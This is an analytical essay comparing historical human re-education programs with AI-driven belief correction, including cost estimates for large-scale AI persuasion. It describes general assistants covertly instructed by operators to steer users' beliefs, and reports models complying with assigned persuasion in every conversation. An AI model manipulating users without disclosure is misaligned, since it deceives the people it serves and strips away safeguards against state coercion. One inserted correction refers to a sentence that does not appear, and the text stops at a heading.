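# Human-run re-education and AI-delivered belief correction: which safeguards would be lost

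## What is being compared, and what is an accidental safeguard?

Re-education is an organized attempt, usually by a state, to replace a person's political or religious beliefs, usually while that person is in custody. Twentieth-century programs relied mainly on people, such as interrogators, clerics, psychologists, guards and fellow prisoners. Conversational AI systems can now do some of the same work by talking with people individually about their beliefs and why they should reconsider them. AI belief correction is the use of such a system to move a person away from a belief that the operator has judged wrong or dangerous. The operator is the government, company or other body that decides which beliefs a program or AI system should correct.

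A human-run program is slow, expensive and hard to hide. It needs staff who are willing to do the job, and the person subjected to it can usually tell what is going on. Some of these features may have protected people, though nobody designed them to. If so, an operator who replaces the staff with software could remove that protection without deciding to.

### The human programs

Thought reform was the Chinese Communist Party's form of re-education in the 1950s, which used confession, group criticism and study. The national campaign began in September 1951, when the premier, Zhou Enlai, called on intellectuals to reform their thinking. The party used the same methods in universities, government offices, businesses and prisons. The most intensive version took place in "revolutionary colleges" for intellectuals.

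In 1999 the Chinese government banned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that combines meditation exercises with moral teaching, and set out to "transform" its practitioners, meaning to get them to renounce it. When practitioners refused, police sent many of them to labor camps and prisons. Former detainees have described torture there.

From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, in China's far west, held Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim peoples in a network of camps. The government called the camps vocational training centers and said they were meant to counter extremism. Outside estimates of the number of detainees reach a million or more.

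Deradicalization programs try to change a person's extremist beliefs. Disengagement programs aim only to end violence. A man who leaves an armed group but still thinks its cause was just has disengaged without deradicalizing. Some programs are voluntary, like Britain's Channel, which offers mentoring to people thought to be at risk of radicalization if they agree to it. Others are compulsory. Under Britain's Desistance and Disengagement Programme, officials can make attendance a condition of release for people convicted of terrorism offences.

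A Channel mentor and a guard in a Xinjiang camp have almost nothing in common morally, but their programs both depend on people who turn up, talk and watch for signs of change. Both also face the problem of feigned compliance, which is saying or doing what a program demands while keeping one's old belief.

### Three AI cases

"AI re-education" could mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

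A debunking dialogue is a conversation in which an AI answers a person's stated reasons for a false belief with evidence. In experiments with volunteers, mostly on conspiracy theories, these dialogues lower belief on average. A person who has chosen such a conversation can also end it by closing the window, so it is about as far from a re-education camp as belief correction gets.

The next case is a chatbot that has been deployed inside an official program. Champion (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*, describes Aldous, which Mythos Labs built on a large language model. In 2025, local rehabilitation programs in Indonesia and the Philippines offered it to 52 former members of Islamic State and two Southeast Asian jihadist groups, who talked to it over WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger. The stated aim is disengagement, but the conversations address the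 thinking and emotions that drew people into militancy, so in practice the line between disengagement and deradicalization blurs. Aldous also generates risk assessments and psychological profiles, which the programs' human practitioners then use.

Mythos Labs reports that 61% of the users showed lower risk after three months and that none showed higher risk. This result is weak evidence on its own because the figures are the company's internal data and the group is small. The product also produces risk assessments, so the improvement may have been measured by the product's own scoring.

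*Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "I would not be" is garbled. It should begin "The result does not count for much on its own:" and then continue as printed.*

Champion adds that very few people convicted of terrorism reoffend anyway. Of 629 people convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2020, about 3% committed further offences, none of them terrorist. This makes it hard to credit any particular program when its participants don't reoffend, and a better-run trial would not remove that difficulty. He also warns that some participants may conceal what they think, and holds that judging this requires a human.

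Aldous also raises the question of consent. The program told participants that its administrators would see everything they wrote, and 80% still chose to talk to the chatbot. That choice was a point of consent, a moment when a program cannot continue unless the person agrees. It is less clear how freely they chose, because people in a rehabilitation program have reasons to look cooperative. The extreme case is captive attention, which a person cannot withdraw because they are in custody, under a legal order or dependent on a service.

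The remaining case is a general assistant, the kind people use for homework and tax forms, with instructions to steer its users away from certain beliefs. Its use for state re-education is a projection, so arguments about it have to be based on debunking experiments, deployments like Aldous, and the fact that operators can already give an assistant instructions its users never see. Identity disclosure means telling people that they are talking to an AI, while intent disclosure means telling them that someone has instructed the AI to change their minds, and in which direction. Users of a general assistant generally know it is an AI, but they would not know about the steering unless the operator told them.

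### The precedent in privacy law

An accidental safeguard is a feature of a program that protected people although nobody intended it to. In hindsight, almost any inconvenience could be called one. Privacy lawyers have examined the idea most carefully, because they keep having to deal with it as new technology appears.

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, starts from the premise that conduct is restrained not only by law but also by prices, social norms and what he calls structure, the physical and technical state of the world. Some structural constraints are deliberate, such as fences. Others are by-products of how things happen to be, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints. For example, paper court files were public, and some contained social security numbers and financial details. But to find these details, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk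 for the files and read through thousands of pages. That tedium protected privacy much as a privacy rule would, until courts put searchable documents on the web.

Surden ties this to the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's definition of rights, on which a person holds a right when other people have a duty not to do something to them. A practical obstacle that reliably stops other people from doing the thing protects the person in much the same way. When technology removes the obstacle, the result is a "rights-shift", which resembles the repeal of a law except that no legislature voted on it. Surden thinks such losses tend to be abrupt and that lawmakers tend to miss them, since a problem that never comes up gets no attention. So the lack of a law does not show that anyone decided to leave people unprotected.

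The same reasoning appears in the Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012). Police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and followed its movements for 28 days. The majority ruled against the government on the narrow ground that officers had physically intruded on the vehicle. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, focused instead on the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Four weeks of constant surveillance would have required a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, and only an unusually important investigation could have justified that.

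Justice Sonia Sotomayor, concurring separately, quoted an earlier decision that named the ordinary checks against police abuse as "limited police resources and community hostility." A cheap tracker avoids the first check. If it is also hidden, it avoids the second, because community hostility depends on people being able to see what the police are doing and has little to do with money.

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, pricing an agent's time at $50 an hour. Covert pursuit with five cars, each carrying one agent, costs $275 an hour including running costs, or $184,800 for 28 days. A GPS tracker costs $240 for the same period, which covers four agent-hours to fit and remove it and a service fee of about $40. Pursuit is therefore 770 times as expensive. These estimates are rough and exclude the price of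 equipment and the time spent reading the data.

Bankston and Soltani put the cost of tracking a car for 28 days with an older radio beeper at $70,760. The beeper let agents follow from a few miles away and cut the bill by more than half, but two agents still had to be on duty the whole time. The price fell sharply only when nobody had to be on duty. Bankston and Soltani suggest that a tenfold fall in cost should trigger constitutional protection, and admit that the line is somewhat arbitrary.

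The cost argument still matters in American law. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court (2026) held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google, even for a short period. The Court relied on a 2018 decision that had quoted Alito's passage on cost, but Alito was one of the three dissenters. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that he gave weight to the short duration and to Chatrie's choice to opt in to sharing his location. These rulings concern searches and do not limit persuasion.

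The analogy is also weak in another way. A GPS tracker does the same job as five cars, arguably better, but a chatbot may not do the same job as a counselor. Champion, who has worked as a mediator with people convicted of terrorism offences, argues that rehabilitation depends on rebuilding social ties and that automated technology cannot replicate this. If he is right, a chatbot conversation costs much less than the old program but does not do the same job.

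Surden notes that structural constraints, such as expense, block harmless and even desirable conduct along with the bad. A shortage of trained staff might keep a state from lecturing millions of people, but it also keeps worried families waiting for help. Expense also does little to protect the people a government most wants to convert. Alito allowed that police might have used the old methods for long-term tracking when investigating extraordinary offences, and a state determined to convert one particular prisoner could likewise always find the interrogators.

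### Three questions for each safeguard

Before calling a feature of the old programs a protection, we therefore need to ask whether it protected anyone, whether AI would remove it, and whether there is evidence that its removal matters.

The tracking of suspects shows how the test works. The expense of tracking protected drivers who were of little interest to the police, and GPS removed most of that expense. On whether this mattered, Bankston and Soltani cite a survey of more than seventy police agencies in which 83% used GPS to track suspects. The practice was therefore common once it was cheap, but the survey does not show that police abused it.

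With belief correction, a candidate safeguard can fail on any of the three questions. The feature may have protected very few people. The operator may keep it, as the programs using Aldous have so far kept their human practitioners. Or the evidence may not exist, since a short experiment with volunteers is a poor guide to the effects of a year of pressure on someone who cannot leave.

"Protect" also has a narrow meaning here, which is to keep a person's beliefs from being changed. Programs that failed to convert people still imprisoned them, and some tortured them. A prisoner who left a labor camp with his beliefs intact had kept something important, but he had lost years of his life and perhaps his health. Inefficiency may even have made the treatment worse, if staff who could not persuade prisoners turned to force. An AI that changed minds without imprisonment or beatings would spare people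 real suffering, but it could also change beliefs that the old methods had failed to change.

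## How far did human re-education change what people believed?

Most of the adults whom researchers followed after thought reform returned to something close to their old beliefs, usually within a few years. This matters for the comparison with AI because if human programs had already converted nearly everyone, there would be little protection left for AI to remove. But the evidence is thin. Much of it comes from small groups of people who got out, and people whom a program failed to convert are more likely to get out than those it converted.

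### Westerners in Chinese prisons

The fullest data come from Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who spent 17 months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, Lifton (1961) describes his interviews with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had been through thought reform. Thirteen of the Westerners were missionaries, and most of the 25 had spent one to five years in prison, usually on flimsy or invented charges of spying. Interrogators kept many of them in chains and short of sleep, and cellmates further along in their own reform badgered them until they confessed. Lifton met most of them soon after they crossed the border and talked to each for an average of 15 to 20 hours.

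Lifton sorted the 25 former prisoners by the beliefs they expressed in the interviews and the emotions underneath. Fifteen were openly confused about what they believed. Eight came out denouncing the Communists. The other two were apparent converts who defended the people who had locked them up. One of them, a Canadian teacher he calls Jane Darrow, told reporters that the Communists had been right to arrest her and that her failure to confess had justified putting her in chains.

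In 1958 Lifton tried to trace his subjects again and got news of 21. He now counted only one lasting convert among them, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, and one or possibly two more among the scores of other released Westerners he had heard about. Most of his subjects had become harsher about Communism than before their arrest.

People returned to their earlier beliefs fairly quickly. Darrow was already drifting back to her old liberal views when Lifton met her, three months after her release. Within about a year, most of the group had got through the worst of the struggle to make sense of what had happened. But they had been harmed. One priest gave rousing lectures about his imprisonment, then admitted to Lifton that for months every staircase had looked to him like a good place to jump from. Lifton believed that no one who went through thought reform in prison ever fully shook off its view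 of the world.

The sample probably undercounts converts. Lifton met two more in Hong Kong, but both refused to discuss their experiences with an American psychiatrist.

A bigger problem is that every one of these people had left China. They went home to families, churches and newspapers that contradicted what they had learned in prison. Father Simon kept his new beliefs for three and a half years despite this, which impressed Lifton as much as any result he saw, but hardly anyone else did. Lifton's cases therefore show that the new beliefs rarely survived a move to a place where nobody shared them, but not whether they would have lasted in China.

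Edgar Schein, a psychologist who had examined American prisoners returning from Korea, also found lasting conversion rare. In his 1960 paper *Brainwashing*, he guesses that no more than about 50 Western civilians ever got the full treatment. Most of the others were held in inefficient prisons, or their captors did not think them worth the effort. Almost all the successes came from a single prison in Beijing, and Schein attributes this partly to its more skilled and motivated staff.

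Schein also describes what happened to the Americans who had seemed converted on release. Several came to wonder how they could have believed what they had professed, and several others still wavered. But some continued to think that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently. Schein drew much of the paper from the book *Coercive Persuasion*, which used interviews with such people, including follow-ups three to five years after the experience. The change looks more lasting than what Lifton found, but Schein was describing people who had seemed converted when they were released, and most of Lifton's subjects had not.

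### Prisoners of war in Korea

During the Korean War, the Chinese army also held several thousand United Nations soldiers and put them through a milder, cruder version of thought reform. The men had to attend daily lectures and group discussions, and their captors rewarded cooperation with better food, cigarettes and freedom of movement. Some of the lectures were completely unconvincing, such as one in which the speaker told the Americans that very few people in their country owned a car.

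Schein puts the amount of actual ideological conversion among American prisoners at "virtually none." Estimates of how many collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on the definition of collaboration. Schein regards these figures as meaningless because the men often could not tell what would count as collaboration. For instance, their letters home were sent only if they included some peace propaganda.

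Twenty-one American prisoners refused to go home when the Korean War ended. They were a tiny share of the men who survived the camps. Their number is also not a reliable count of converts, because a man who had informed on other prisoners had good reason to fear going home, whether or not he had come to believe in communism.

### Pretending to believe

Feigned compliance largely explains the gap between the collaboration and conversion figures. A CIA memorandum found little scientific evidence for brainwashing, but concluded that a captor could make almost anyone give a false statement, as long as the captor controlled the timing and the person did not have to keep up the lie for long.

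Prisoners who only pretended to believe in thought reform had to keep up the pretense for months or years, in front of cellmates who were looking for signs of insincerity. Some managed. A Belgian bishop whom Lifton calls Hans Barker silently translated the lessons into Catholic terms, thinking of God when the group discussed the state and of his parishioners when it discussed the people. This let him confess to shortcomings sincerely, since he believed he had many in the eyes of God. He used his bad eyesight and hearing to stay out of study sessions when he could, and he avoided getting close to the other prisoners for fear of weakening. Even so, he told Lifton he had been "almost converted" in the early weeks.

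Darrow set out to pretend convincingly that she was progressive. Her cellmates complained that she was insincere, and she began to despise herself for pretending. As she tried to prove her sincerity, she gradually became sincere. She never fully accepted that she was a spy, but by the end she believed a good deal of what she had at first only recited.

Pretending to comply therefore protected some people's beliefs but led others toward the beliefs they were feigning. Lifton's account suggests that it worked less well for someone who felt guilty about lying and better for someone who had another set of beliefs to hold on to. Two cases are too few to establish this, and anyone who pretended perfectly would have fooled Lifton too.

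### Chinese citizens

Thought reform was mainly for Chinese people, and the case that it sincerely converted them is much stronger than it is for Westerners. Lifton's 15 Chinese subjects had all left for Hong Kong, so he treats them as a sample of the program's failures. But he asked each of them how the people around them had reacted, and their answers agreed closely. By their account, the program had worked far better on Chinese people than on Westerners.

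From these refugees' accounts, Lifton judged that a sizable number of Chinese between 15 and 22, perhaps a majority, had been wholehearted converts in the early 1950s. He thought converts were much rarer among people over about thirty. Most common among intellectuals were the people he calls adapters, who were partly persuaded and mostly concerned with finding a place in the new society. These estimates are secondhand, but the refugees had no obvious motive to exaggerate the success of a regime they had fled.

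In early 1956 Zhou Enlai cited a government survey of 141 teachers at four colleges, in which the share of "progressive elements" had risen from 18% to 41% in six years. The true figure was probably lower, because officials were grading people who knew which answers were expected. Even if 41% was accurate, more than half of the teachers still fell short of the goal after two waves of national campaigns.

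A rougher test came in 1957, when Mao Zedong pressed intellectuals to criticize the Communist Party in the Hundred Flowers campaign. They were slow to start, but then for about a month they attacked almost everything, including Mao's integrity and thought reform, which one professor at Peking University called "rather repulsive." Students there covered a "Democratic Wall" with protests, and the idea spread to universities across the country. Almost 90% of students belonged to the Communist Youth Corps, according to two of them who later talked to Lifton, and some of the Corps's leaders helped lead the protests.

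Some of the conversions had surely been fake all along, but others may have been sincere. One of Lifton's two informants said that many students had held an almost religious belief in Communism's perfection until the news of Stalin's crimes and the Soviet suppression of Hungary shattered it. Either way, years of pressure had not produced a lasting belief, even among young people who never left the country. Lifton warns against drawing statistics from such an emotional episode, and nobody knows how many intellectuals shared the critics' views.

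He concluded that thought reform after the Communist takeover had peaked in about 1951 or 1952 and that repeating it brought diminishing returns, partly because people came to resent it. In 1958 official commentators considered "only a few" intellectuals fully acceptable, though they may have been exaggerating to spur people on.

### Pitești

Communist Romania came close to testing whether more violence would have produced more conversions than the failed Chinese programs did. Its prisons held many students from the Iron Guard, a fascist movement. Re-education began among them at Suceava prison in October 1948, without organized torture. Prisoners lectured one another on Lenin and historical materialism and wrote communist songs. By April 1949 up to 100 had joined, many apparently hoping for a shorter sentence or parcels from home. That month the organizers moved to Pitești prison, where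 most of the students refused to join.

On November 25, 1949, a group of prisoners led by Eugen Țurcanu, himself a former Iron Guard member, began to use torture. The prison's political officer backed them, and guards often joined in. They beat their victims unconscious, deprived them of water and forced them to eat excrement.

To make the torture stop, a prisoner had to "unmask" himself in stages. First he confessed everything he had done or said against the prison administration, and then everything he had hidden from interrogators before his imprisonment. Next he wrote an autobiography in which he publicly accused his family of crimes and incest. After discussions of communist doctrine, he had to help torture the next group.

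The procedure produced confessions, names and new torturers. Whether it changed belief is much harder to judge, and Țurcanu's group did not trust its own results. They put some prisoners through the whole procedure again, either because they thought a man had held something back or because he had not hit the others hard enough. They were judging sincerity by how hard a man hit, so they had no good way of knowing what he thought.

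The violence ended in the early 1950s, and in 1954 a Romanian court sentenced Țurcanu to death. No psychiatrist interviewed the victims as they came out. Some later wrote that they recovered their religious faith once the torture was over, so at least some people regained their beliefs after some of the worst treatment devised to change them. These memoirs cannot establish what share of victims recovered their faith, because those who never did would have had less reason to write one.

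### Relapse among Falun Gong practitioners

The Chinese state's planning papers contain evidence that re-education often did not last. In 2010, eleven years after banning Falun Gong, the Communist Party began a three-year national campaign to "transform" practitioners. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), which monitors human rights there, collected local documents about the campaign. CECC's *Communist Party Calls for Increased Efforts To "Transform" Falun Gong Practitioners* (2011) lists its aims as getting more people to renounce the practice, keeping those who had renounced it from going back, and returning them to normal life.

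Officials in the city of Ruichang aimed to halve, by the end of 2009, the number of practitioners who had not renounced Falun Gong. They also aimed to keep "recidivists" and "unstable people" to within 10% of those who had renounced it. The 10% figure was a target, so the real rate could have been higher or lower, but officials would hardly have set a limit on relapse if they had not seen any.

Cheng Dongxiao, who ran the anti-cult office in a district of Nanjing, gave a much higher number in a 2014 interview with the Chinese newspaper *Southern Weekly*, translated by the American human rights group Dui Hua. He put the relapse rate among "cult members" at 70% to 80%, about the same as for drug addicts. The figure covered several banned groups, and he did not explain where it came from. He was also promoting his own new center, which used less coercive methods, so a high failure rate for the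 usual approach helped his case. But he was a serving official describing work he had done for 15 years.

Some of the people described as relapsing may never have changed their beliefs. At the end of a three-month study class, each person had to write a set of statements that included a guarantee, a repentance and a promise to sever ties. Cheng conceded that some people wrote them all and went home with their beliefs unchanged, and that a few came out more committed. Official files don't distinguish people who never changed from those who changed and later reverted.

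The success figures have a similar flaw. Zhang Jing, a sociologist and former believer who studied the program in 13 cities and counties, found that officials cared only about their "conversion rate", which led to false reporting. Both participants and officials therefore had reasons to report conversions that had not happened.

### Deradicalization

Results from programs for people convicted of terrorism are at least as hard to interpret, even though some of these programs operate in countries where outside researchers can get the data. The obvious outcome to measure is reoffending, but it is rare. In the American database that Champion cites, the few who offended again accounted for 20 offenses, only 11 of them after release from prison. Among ordinary criminals, the reoffending rate can exceed 30% to 60% within three to five years.

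Suppose that 3% of people reoffend without a program and that a good program halves that rate. By a rough calculation using the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 1,500 people in the program and another 1,500 outside it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly five times as many people as the American database contains for two decades. Few programs have a proper comparison group of any size.

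Champion also cites a study of 105 jihadist attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022, which found that about 9% of the 133 attackers already had a terrorism conviction. This is the share of attackers who had earlier convictions, not the share of convicts who went on to attack. Very few released prisoners attack anyone, but there are so few attackers that these prisoners still make up a noticeable share of them.

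Reoffending rates also don't measure belief. A man who never reoffends may have been deradicalized, or he may hold the same beliefs and have decided not to risk prison again. An evaluator has to ask him to find out which, and he knows that his answer may affect his release or supervision. The prisoners in Chinese cells had a similar incentive to give the expected answer.

Deradicalization programs may well help people in ways that a conviction rate doesn't measure, such as finding work or getting back in touch with family. But there is no solid estimate of how many participants give up extremist beliefs because of a program, so deradicalization provides no baseline to compare an AI system against.

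### Whether the state needed belief

Governments may often have wanted obedience rather than sincere belief, and by that measure these programs look more successful. Schein thought that one unstated purpose of thought reform was to produce obedient citizens and officials, and visitors to China in the 1950s often remarked on how alike everyone spoke and acted. He also considered it possible that the Chinese had sold their ideology to their own population better than other totalitarian regimes had. In Korea, the Chinese converted almost nobody, but they got broadcasts, petitions and confessions to germ warfare that embarrassed the United States.

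The end of the Hundred Flowers campaign fits this reading too. Once the Party turned on its critics, the protests stopped abruptly. One of Lifton's informants recalled that many of the fiercest student critics then denounced the "rightists" more loudly than anyone. If the Party wanted quiet universities, it had them again, whatever the students thought in private.

Private belief still affected what people did when the pressure eased, as the Party had found out a few weeks earlier. It mattered more in the Falun Gong campaign. Officials had already collected signed renunciations, which should have been enough if they wanted only outward conformity. But they spent another three years trying to stop people from going back to the practice, because a person who still believes can start meditating again at home. A method that changed the belief itself would be useful to officials with that problem.

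## How many people could human staff reach, and how many could AI?

Changing beliefs one person at a time takes a lot of conversation. In the human programs, staff or fellow prisoners had to do the talking, which limited how many people a program could work on closely. A chatbot can hold a million conversations at once, each costing between a few cents and a couple of dollars an hour. But persuasion was only part of the work in a re-education camp, and outside the camps an operator first has to get people to talk to the chatbot.

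### Staff in the Xinjiang camps

The most detailed staffing records come from Xinjiang. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) analyzed documents that a hacker took from police computers in two counties. In one of them, Shufu (also called Konasheher), the authorities were holding about 23,000 people in camps, detention centers and prisons in 2018, or more than 12% of the adults.

Officials already used software to help choose whom to detain. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) reports that a police data system recommended at least 10,000 people in the county for detention or closer examination. Officials also cited use of Zapya, a file-sharing app, as a reason to detain people.

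Almost seven-eighths of the county's adults stayed out of custody, but it is hard to know how many did so because of a staff shortage. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that officials in Qira county, who expected about 12,000 detainees, left many projects out of the budget for lack of funds. But Xi Jinping supported further spending on facilities and staff as the number of detainees rose, according to a ChinaFile analysis of a leaked speech by the minister of public security.

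Most camp staff were there to guard detainees. Shufu's "New" camp had 3,722 detainees in August 2018. Zenz counts 334 police there, 54 of them regular officers and 280 auxiliaries, or one for every 11 detainees. The BBC counted more than 366, according to The New Arab's *China police 'shoot to kill' disobedient Uyghurs in internment camps*. A second camp in the county had 331 police for 4,528 detainees, or one for every 14. Police duties at the New camp included patrolling with weapons to intimidate detainees and standing guard in class with shields, batons and handcuffs.

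In *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts*, Zenz (2019) found that Poskam county had budgeted for 212 teaching staff and 435 security guards in its camps in 2019. Only about a third of these posts were for teaching, and some of the teaching in the Xinjiang camps was Mandarin lessons. Qira county assigned 810 of its 2,619 assistant police to camps. Their wages cost 36.1 million yuan, nearly three times what the county spent on ordinary vocational education.

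Much of the instruction took place in groups. One witness saw a man in police uniform teaching Mandarin to a large class of women on the other side of a metal fence. Photographs from another county show guards standing over detainees who are watching an official's speech on television. In a classified 2017 order, the regional authorities banned private exchanges between staff and detainees and reserved "assault-style" re-education for people who resisted, had a negative attitude or understood the lessons poorly. Detainees could therefore hope to avoid the most intensive treatment by giving the right answers, even if they did not believe them.

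A small staff could still put considerable pressure on detainees by using other detainees. The second Shufu camp had recruited 446 detainees, about one in ten, as informants. In the thought reform prisons that Lifton studied, cellmates badgered each other.

The lack of individual attention was also partly a choice. If one worker can manage 30 hours of conversation a week, the New camp needed about 124 workers to give every detainee an hour a week, which is well under half the size of its police force. The authorities could probably have paid for these workers, but they spent the money on guards.

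### An hour a week for a million people

Suppose an operator wants to give a million people one hour of individual conversation a week for a year. If each worker provides 30 contact hours a week, the operator needs about 33,300 workers, plus supervisors, trainers and cover for illness and holidays.

These workers would not have to cost much, and the Xinjiang government could have afforded them. The Taipei Times reports that an assistant police officer in Xinjiang earns 4,100 yuan a month. At that rate, the whole workforce would cost about 1.64 billion yuan a year, or $234 million at seven yuan to the dollar. In 2018 the government spent almost as much, 1.6 billion yuan, on food subsidies for its camps, enough to feed just under a million people.

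Finding the workers would have been harder. The New camp had already drafted about a quarter of its regular officers from other provinces, and most of its auxiliaries were Uyghurs guarding other Uyghurs.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. We can estimate how many tokens an hour of conversation would use from the pace of the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Conversations with British volunteers had a median of six turns and a median length of 14 minutes, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words. An hour at that pace has about 26 turns.

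The estimate also needs these assumptions:

- Each AI reply takes 400 tokens and each message from the person takes 50.
- The operator supplies 2,000 tokens of instructions and notes about the person.
- The model reads the instructions and the whole conversation again at every turn, and the operator pays for this.
- The model does no hidden reasoning before it replies, which would cost extra.

The output is then 26 × 400 = 10,400 tokens. The input is much larger because of the rereading:

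26 × 2,000 + 50 × (1 + 2 + … + 26) + 400 × (0 + 1 + … + 25) ≈ 200,000 tokens

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists one of the strongest public models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an hour costs about $2.01. Caching, which discounts text the model has already processed, lowers this to about $0.56, excluding any fee for storing the text.

GPT-5.6 Luna is much cheaper, at about five cents an hour. OpenAI cut its price by roughly 80% three weeks after launch, to 20 cents and $1.20 per million tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). These prices are from the summer and fall of 2026, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

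| Who does the talking | Cost per hour | Cost per year for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Professional canvasser, at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid | £140 | £7.3 billion |
| Worker on a Xinjiang assistant police officer's pay | $4.50 | $234 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.01 | $105 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with caching | $0.56 | $29 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.05 | $2.7 million |

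The saving depends heavily on which rows we compare. Luna costs about 1/86 as much as a worker on Xinjiang pay, while Fable without caching costs a little less than half as much. Bankston and Soltani set a tenfold fall in cost as their threshold for police tracking. Luna far exceeds that threshold, but Fable falls short of it even with caching.

Adding speech would narrow the gap further. At the rates on OpenAI's *Pricing* page, live transcription and a synthetic voice add about $1.70 an hour, so a spoken hour with Luna would cost about $1.76.

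An AI can also produce far more argument in an hour than a person can type. The elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI began its much longer replies almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The experiments involved volunteers discussing British policy, so the results may not apply to a detainee's religious beliefs.

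Hiring may be the bigger difference. An operator would need months to recruit and train 33,300 staff, and some of them would disobey. With software, an operator could go from reaching a thousand people to reaching a million mostly by buying more computing time.

### Guards and food

In a camp, conversation costs much less than confinement. If Poskam had replaced all 212 of its teaching staff with software, it would still have needed its 435 guards. Qira's wages for camp police come to about 3,000 yuan ($430) a year for each of its 12,000 expected detainees. This is an underestimate, because some of those detainees were in detention centers with other guards. The regional food subsidy comes to roughly another $230 per person. An hour of conversation a week would add less than $3 a year with Luna and about $105 with Fable.

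So AI would do little to help a state lock up more people. It could give detainees more individual attention, but judging by the Shufu figures, human staff could have done that too if the authorities had wanted it. Guarding and persuading also overlap. An armed officer in the room changes how a detainee listens to a lesson, and the same threat would help a chatbot that replaced the teacher.

AI would make more difference to people who were never in a camp. Lecturing them individually would have required a second workforce far larger than the camps' staff. Software could reach them at home without guards or buildings, although most people can ignore it there.

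### The cost of getting people to talk

Political campaigns already face this problem, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs them. The paper treats persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to take part.

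In one set of experiments, a chatbot was about as persuasive as a campaign video. On one immigration question, both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. The researchers then tried to recruit people for chatbot conversations in the real world.

The campaign spent $199.74 on Meta ads and got 55 conversations. Running the AI added about five cents per conversation, for a total of $3.68 each. If each conversation raises the chance of support by 5 percentage points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the cost per supporter to $53, and recruiting through Prolific, a paid-survey website, lowered it to $48. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75.

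Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, but their comparison with the chatbot depends heavily on their assumptions. Ads get less attention in real life than in an experiment, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, while assuming that the chatbot would keep its entire effect. With the median answer, video ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, making the chatbot roughly seven to ten times as expensive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot.

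Their finding about the first step is more solid. In the unpaid ad campaign, the AI accounted for little more than 1% of the cost of a conversation. The supply of recruits was also limited. The ad that offered payment reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations once, whereas the million people in the worked example would have to come back every week.

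Better models are more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer chatbots raised support on the same immigration question by about 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third. But people still have to talk to the chatbot, and Simon considers getting their attention the harder part.

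An operator who controls a popular assistant doesn't need to find willing listeners, because its users have already come to ask about something else. Chen and colleagues cited an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, more than a thousand times the number of active Prolific users in the United States. For such an operator, or one with a captive audience, the extra cost of steering a conversation could be close to zero. Other operators are now limited mostly by finding willing listeners rather than by paying staff.

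### The same mistake for everyone

Human programs varied by place and by official. Schein traced almost all the successful conversions of Westerners to a single Beijing prison, so a prisoner's chances of keeping his beliefs depended partly on where his captors sent him. This variation also helped people notice failures. Cheng Dongxiao, the Nanjing anti-cult official, could criticize the usual methods partly because he ran a center that used different ones.

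A single model with a single instruction removes much of this variation. Suppose each of the 33,300 workers independently has a 1% chance of treating some true belief as false. About 333 of them would make the mistake and pass it on to about 10,000 people. One model with the same 1% chance of error would have a 99% chance of misleading nobody and a 1% chance of misleading all one million people. The average number of people misled is the same. But if the model is wrong, everyone in the program gets the same wrong answer, so people who compare notes will find no disagreement.

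Real workers do not make errors independently, because they share manuals, quotas and superiors. In Xinjiang, orders from the top made many errors uniform, even though no chatbot was involved. A rule that treats users of a file-sharing app as suspects can lead workers to make the same mistake across a whole county.

The nearest evidence on chatbots is mixed. In the first of the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, all four models agreed to carry out the assigned persuasion in every conversation, but they responded differently to instructions. Earlier research had found that telling a chatbot to rely on information made it more persuasive. In this experiment, that instruction slightly increased the effect of three models but cut GPT-4.1's from about 17 points to 13. An operator who had given everyone GPT-4.1 with that instruction would have weakened every conversation, and might not have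 noticed without a comparison group.

That mistake would have protected people from the operator, but a uniform error could just as easily harm them. Variation among human staff didn't always protect people either, since it also produced Pitești. A uniform error is easier to correct once someone finds it. An auditor can put the same question to one model thousands of times, which nobody could do with 33,300 workers, and a single change then fixes the answer for everyone. This only helps if the operator gives the auditor access and accepts that the answer was wrong.

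## What did staff do that software might not: refuse, relent and leak?

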